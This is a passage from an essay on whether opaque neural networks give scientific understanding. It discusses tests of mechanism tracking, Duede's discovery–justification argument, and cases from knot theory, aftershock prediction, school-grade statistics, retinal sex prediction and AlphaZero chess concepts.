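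A network can therefore be said to track a mechanism to some extent, provided one specifies the kind of change and the range. One could score this by comparing the predicted response with the actual one. Suppose a forecast is 1 degree too low when a heatwave breaks the record by 2 degrees, and 2 degrees too low when it breaks it by 4. Beyond the record, the forecast rises only half as fast as the temperature, so the network scores 0.5. A perfect network would score 1, and one that never forecast above the old record would score 0. The same network might score close to 1 on ordinary days, so no single number would describe it. Researchers also need to specify the range before the test, or they could excuse any failure by saying it lay outside the range.

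The most telling test would combine two changes that cancel out. Researchers could make CDK2's binding site negatively charged, so that it repels ATP, and then replace ATP with a positively charged molecule of similar shape, which should bind again. A network that relies on the evolutionary record would put the molecule in the site both times, while one that had only learned to treat unfamiliar sites as non-binding would do so neither time. To get both cases right, a network would have to respond to the charges themselves. Laboratory measurements of binding would be a better standard than simulations, which put unaltered ATP in its site only 61 per cent of the time.

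For weather, researchers could train a network without strong cyclones, as Sun and colleagues did, and start it from a storm just below the cut-off. Adding moisture to the air should push the storm past the cut-off, and removing it should cancel the effect. A physics-based model could show how large each response should be. The method in Hakim and Agrawal's *Gray Swan Factory* (2026) could supply harder cases. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona so that a weather model produced a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. If a physics-based model produced a similar storm from the same altered conditions, that would be evidence that the weather model had responded to the changes as the atmosphere would.

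## Can people gain understanding from a network that stays opaque?

People may learn about the world from a network even if nobody knows how far it tracks a mechanism. They can treat its output as a hint about where to look, and then establish the result without the network. They can also use the network as a whole to estimate how things vary together in the data, ignoring its internal states. Neither approach assumes that any internal state stands for a part of the mechanism.

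### Hints from a black box

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that philosophers worry too much about opacity because they overlook how scientists use networks. He relies on Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that an idea is right. A chemist might get the idea for a molecule's structure from a dream. Other chemists will want laboratory evidence for the structure, but they don't need to know how the dream produced the idea. Duede thinks an opaque network can supply ideas in the same way, and that its opacity matters mainly when scientists present its output as a finding.

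One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot by its invariants, quantities that stay the same no matter how someone pulls the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Mathematicians had thought the two types might be connected but didn't know how.

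In 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so there was probably a connection to find. The researchers then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input. Three inputs mattered most: the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, and another number, λ. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity:

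slope = real part of λ/μ

If λ is 16 and μ is 1 + i, then λ/μ is 8 − 8i and the slope is 8. The mathematicians guessed how the slope relates to the signature, found knots that broke the rule, revised it and proved the result:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The number c is the same for every knot the theorem covers. The injectivity radius is small if the space around the knot is narrow somewhere. Suppose a knot has slope 8 and the right-hand side comes to 3. Twice the signature must then lie between 5 and 11, and since a knot's signature is always even, it has to be 4.

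Anyone can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved. Duede argues that measuring the influence of each input doesn't make the network less opaque, because the inputs were never opaque and the mathematicians could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. This seems right, but it also shows how much the method depended on inputs that mathematicians had already defined. If the network had learned from pictures of knots, a list of important pixels probably wouldn't have suggested a formula.

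Duede's example from geophysics lacks even this step. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. They divided the ground into cells and scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a cell with an aftershock gets a higher score than a cell without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85, so the theory was missing something predictable.

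The researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. One was the maximum change in shear stress, the stress that makes rocks slide past one another. This regularity suggests a mechanism, since a change in stress could plausibly make a fault slip. Evidence that it does has to come from physics and other earthquakes.

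### When the hint becomes the finding

Duede's argument doesn't cover some of the best-known scientific networks. A biologist who looks up a predicted protein structure usually wants the structure itself, and Duede gives protein folding as an example of an output that needs justification. The same is true of a medical diagnosis that a doctor acts on. Most people who use a weather forecast also want the forecast itself.

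Discovery also involves choosing which ideas to pursue, and Duede notes that some philosophers treat this as a separate step from coming up with them. Pursuing a bad idea about a drug may waste years and harm patients, whereas a bad conjecture about knots wastes a few months. A network's reliability therefore matters before anyone tries to justify a result. Duede thinks accuracy on new data is enough to guide the choice of what to pursue, a view that is more convincing when mistakes do little harm.

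Outside mathematics, it can also be hard to justify a result independently of the network. A proof is valid wherever the conjecture came from, but an empirical test may share the network's weaknesses if it uses the same kind of data. For example, new weather records would only confirm the correlation between barometer readings and storms. Someone would have to push the barometer's needle down to find out that it does not cause storms.

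Justin (2024), in *Deep Learning in Science*, reviews this debate and sides with the pessimists. He relies on Räz and Beisbart's objection that guiding research is not explaining, and on Boge's worry that scientists may be unable to tell what a network has picked up. The knot and earthquake cases are a partial answer, because scientists did work out what mattered in both, though by comparing the network with quantities they already had. People also understood more only once they had a theorem or a better theory, which Duede could readily accept.

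### Averages instead of internal states

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) agree with the sceptics that individual weights and units usually don't stand for anything in the world. They argue that the network as a whole still does, because of how it learns. Suppose two students have identical records, and one gets a grade of 8 and the other 12. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting 10 for both, with a total error of 4 + 4 = 8. Predicting 8 would give 0 + 16 = 16. With enough data, an ideal network trained this way would output the average result for every combination of inputs. Other loss functions lead to other quantities, such as the median or the probability of each outcome.

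A trained network is therefore an estimate of part of the data's distribution, and scientists can use it to answer questions about that distribution. Freiesleben and colleagues call a method for doing this a property descriptor. Suppose a network predicts the maths grades, from 0 to 20, of 20 students at a school, based on their weekly hours of study and whether they have few or many absences.

| Weekly study | Few absences | Many absences |
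|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Predicted grade 11 (4 students) | Predicted grade 7 (6 students) |
| 6 hours | Predicted grade 13 (8 students) | Predicted grade 9 (2 students) |

The method has four steps:

1. Turn the question into a statistical quantity. Here it is the average grade of students who study for a given number of hours.
2. Show that an ideal network would be enough to calculate it, and list what else is needed. This network also takes absences into account, so the calculation needs the share of students with few and many absences at each number of hours.
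3. Do the calculation with the actual network and data. For 2 hours, the average is (4 × 11 + 6 × 7)/10 = 8.6. For 6 hours, it is (8 × 13 + 2 × 9)/10 = 12.2.
4. Estimate how far these answers may be from the truth.

Freiesleben and colleagues applied the method to school records from Portugal to study how grades in Portuguese relate to grades in maths. A straight line fitted to the two grades rose by 0.77 points in maths for each point in Portuguese. A network that used all the recorded features had a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the line. When the researchers averaged the network's predictions at each Portuguese grade, the relationship held only between about 8 and 17. Few students had grades outside that range, so the estimates there were very uncertain.

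They also tested whether the Portuguese grade contains information about maths that the other features lack. They scrambled the Portuguese grades while preserving their relationship with the other features, and the network's predictions got worse by more than the estimated uncertainty.

Many popular interpretation methods don't preserve such relationships. For example, they may calculate a prediction for a student who studies 30 hours a week and misses every class. This can help find faults in a network, but scientists can't learn anything about actual students from it.

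### Two errors and a missing cause

The answers can be wrong because the trained network differs from the ideal one (model error) or because researchers average over a limited number of cases (estimation error). For example, if one more of the ten students who study for 6 hours had many absences, the average would be (7 × 13 + 3 × 9)/10 = 11.8 instead of 12.2.

To estimate model error, researchers can retrain the network on resampled data and repeat the calculation. If three versions give 11.6, 12.2 and 12.8, the answer is uncertain by at least about half a point. In the Portuguese example, most of the uncertainty came from model error. But retraining can't reveal a mistake that all the versions share, such as a tendency to underestimate the best students. Freiesleben and colleagues say their combined error margins are valid only if the estimates are unbiased.

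Even without any error, the answers would describe associations. At the invented school, students who study for 6 hours score 3.6 points higher on average than those who study for 2, but four more hours of study wouldn't necessarily raise a student's grade by that much. Among students with similar absences, the difference is only 2 points. The other 1.6 points arise because students who study more also tend to miss fewer classes.

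A researcher could remove this part by using the same mix of absences for both groups. In the whole school, 12 students have few absences and 8 have many. With this mix, the averages are (12 × 11 + 8 × 7)/20 = 9.4 and (12 × 13 + 8 × 9)/20 = 11.4. The difference of 2 points is the causal effect of study if absences are the only thing that influences both study and grades.

That assumption may be false. If an interest in maths leads students both to study more and to get better grades, 2 points is probably too high. If studying makes students less likely to skip class, 2 points leaves out part of the benefit. The network would make the same predictions in all these cases. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore say that causal conclusions require further assumptions or data from interventions, as with the barometer.

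They also admit that scientists could often estimate such averages directly from the data, and that other statistical methods may be better for standard questions. Using a network instead makes most sense if the network already exists and its data are private or hard to process. Their proposal gives scientists a sound way to learn about associations from an opaque model, but not necessarily a way to learn more than they could have with good statistics.

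Images are a harder case because a doctor asks about blood vessels but the network takes in pixels, and no formula translates between the two. Freiesleben and colleagues consider this one of the most pressing problems in interpretability research.

### Men's and women's retinas

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye specialists could not do this and knew of no visible difference between male and female retinas. The network's AUC was 0.97.

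Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated this result. A later network, described in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, came close. It was trained on 84,743 photographs and had an AUC of 0.93. Its accuracy was 86.5 per cent on photographs from the same collection and 78.6 per cent on 252 photographs from an eye clinic. Retinal photographs therefore do contain information about sex, though some of it may be specific to one collection.

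Poplin and colleagues' saliency maps mostly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but did not show how male and female eyes differed there. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues went further in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, using explanation methods only as a source of hypotheses. They trained their own network, then altered photographs to make it more confident that an eye was male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like lines and a dark ring around the optic disc.

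From such pictures they drew up 14 hypotheses about measurable differences. Testing so many is risky. If all 14 were false and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent. The researchers therefore tested the hypotheses on 100 photographs that had played no part in training, and nine passed. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, with a correction for multiple tests, and five passed again. Men's retinas had:

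- a greater total length of blood vessels;
- more branches;
- more points where vessels meet or end;
- more of the upper outer quarter covered by vessels;
- a darker area around the optic disc.

*Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), an earlier version of the study, shows why the second and third steps were necessary. The altered photographs suggested that men's optic discs have sharper edges, but measurements of real eyes found no significant difference. The sharper edges reflected something about the network, or the method that produced the pictures, rather than about retinas.

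The confirmed differences are small. The largest, in the number of meeting points, is 0.3 standard deviations. If the measurements follow bell curves, someone using this feature alone would classify about 56 per cent of eyes correctly. The evidence for some of the differences is fairly weak. Two only just passed the threshold. The 400 photographs came from 297 people, and two eyes of the same person tend to be alike, so there was less independent evidence than the tests assumed. All 500 test photographs also came from one hospital in Vancouver, which had supplied some of the training data.

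Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, they did no better than chance at telling male from female retinas, and afterwards they did much better. People had thus learned from a network something they could use without it. This fits Duede's account well, because the measurements would be just as good if the idea for them had come from somewhere else. For the same reason, the measurements don't show that the network relies on these five features.

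Much of what networks use probably remains unknown. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) describe a simple statistical model that identifies the sex of people over 40 with 80.4 per cent accuracy. It uses 42 human-chosen features, such as the colour around the optic disc and the angles of the main vessels. They compare this with 97 per cent accuracy for networks, which exaggerates the gap because Poplin's figure is an AUC, not an accuracy. The network with an AUC of 0.93 had an accuracy of only 86.5 per cent.

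The retina studies have established regularities, but any explanation of why the retinas differ is still a guess. Yamashita and colleagues suspect sex hormones, partly because their method was right for 56.3 per cent of children at the age of 8.5 and 73.1 per cent at 11.5, after puberty typically begins. They looked for further support among 1,653 people on the Japanese island of Kumejima. Women with high blood pressure had slightly more feminine retinas, although they might be expected to have less feminine ones, because female hormones seem to protect against high blood pressure. The difference appeared only in women aged 50 or over, and the researchers suggest that these women had lost the protection of high hormone levels at menopause. They present this as a hypothesis, which would need to be tested on new people, as the 14 hypotheses were.

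Such a regularity could easily be specific to one set of photographs. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), for example, a network was more likely to classify an eye as male if the blood vessels behind the retina were clearly visible. Earlier research had suggested the opposite. A panel of experts suspected that the men and women in the data differed in pigmentation or short-sightedness. The same method linked wider retinal veins to smoking and narrower arteries to high blood pressure, links that doctors already knew about. Those two results are a reason to trust the method more, but they aren't enough to establish which of its new results are true of people in general.

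### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero that go beyond what chess players already know. Four leading grandmasters were shown positions that illustrate these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

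AlphaZero did not stay completely opaque in this study, because the researchers had to extract the concepts from it, but they didn't need to explain how it chooses its moves. The result is also relevant to Boge's worry about features for which nobody has a concept, since people seem able to learn at least some unfamiliar concepts. However, because the method looks for concepts people can learn, it cannot show how many others people cannot learn.

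Everyone involved already knew the rules of chess, which are the mechanism in this case. The grandmasters learned which plans tend to work under those rules. This resembles the theorem about knots, which follows from definitions that mathematicians already had. But a chess concept has no comparable proof. The evidence that people learned it consists of four players' results, and players may also improve just by practising on unusual positions.

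Researchers could find out how much the concepts themselves contributed by comparing the grandmasters with equally strong players who practised on other positions from AlphaZero's games. They could also test for the abilities on Hills's list by asking the grandmasters to explain why a move works, and then moving one piece so that it no longer does. A player who had only memorised the pattern would probably recommend the same move again.
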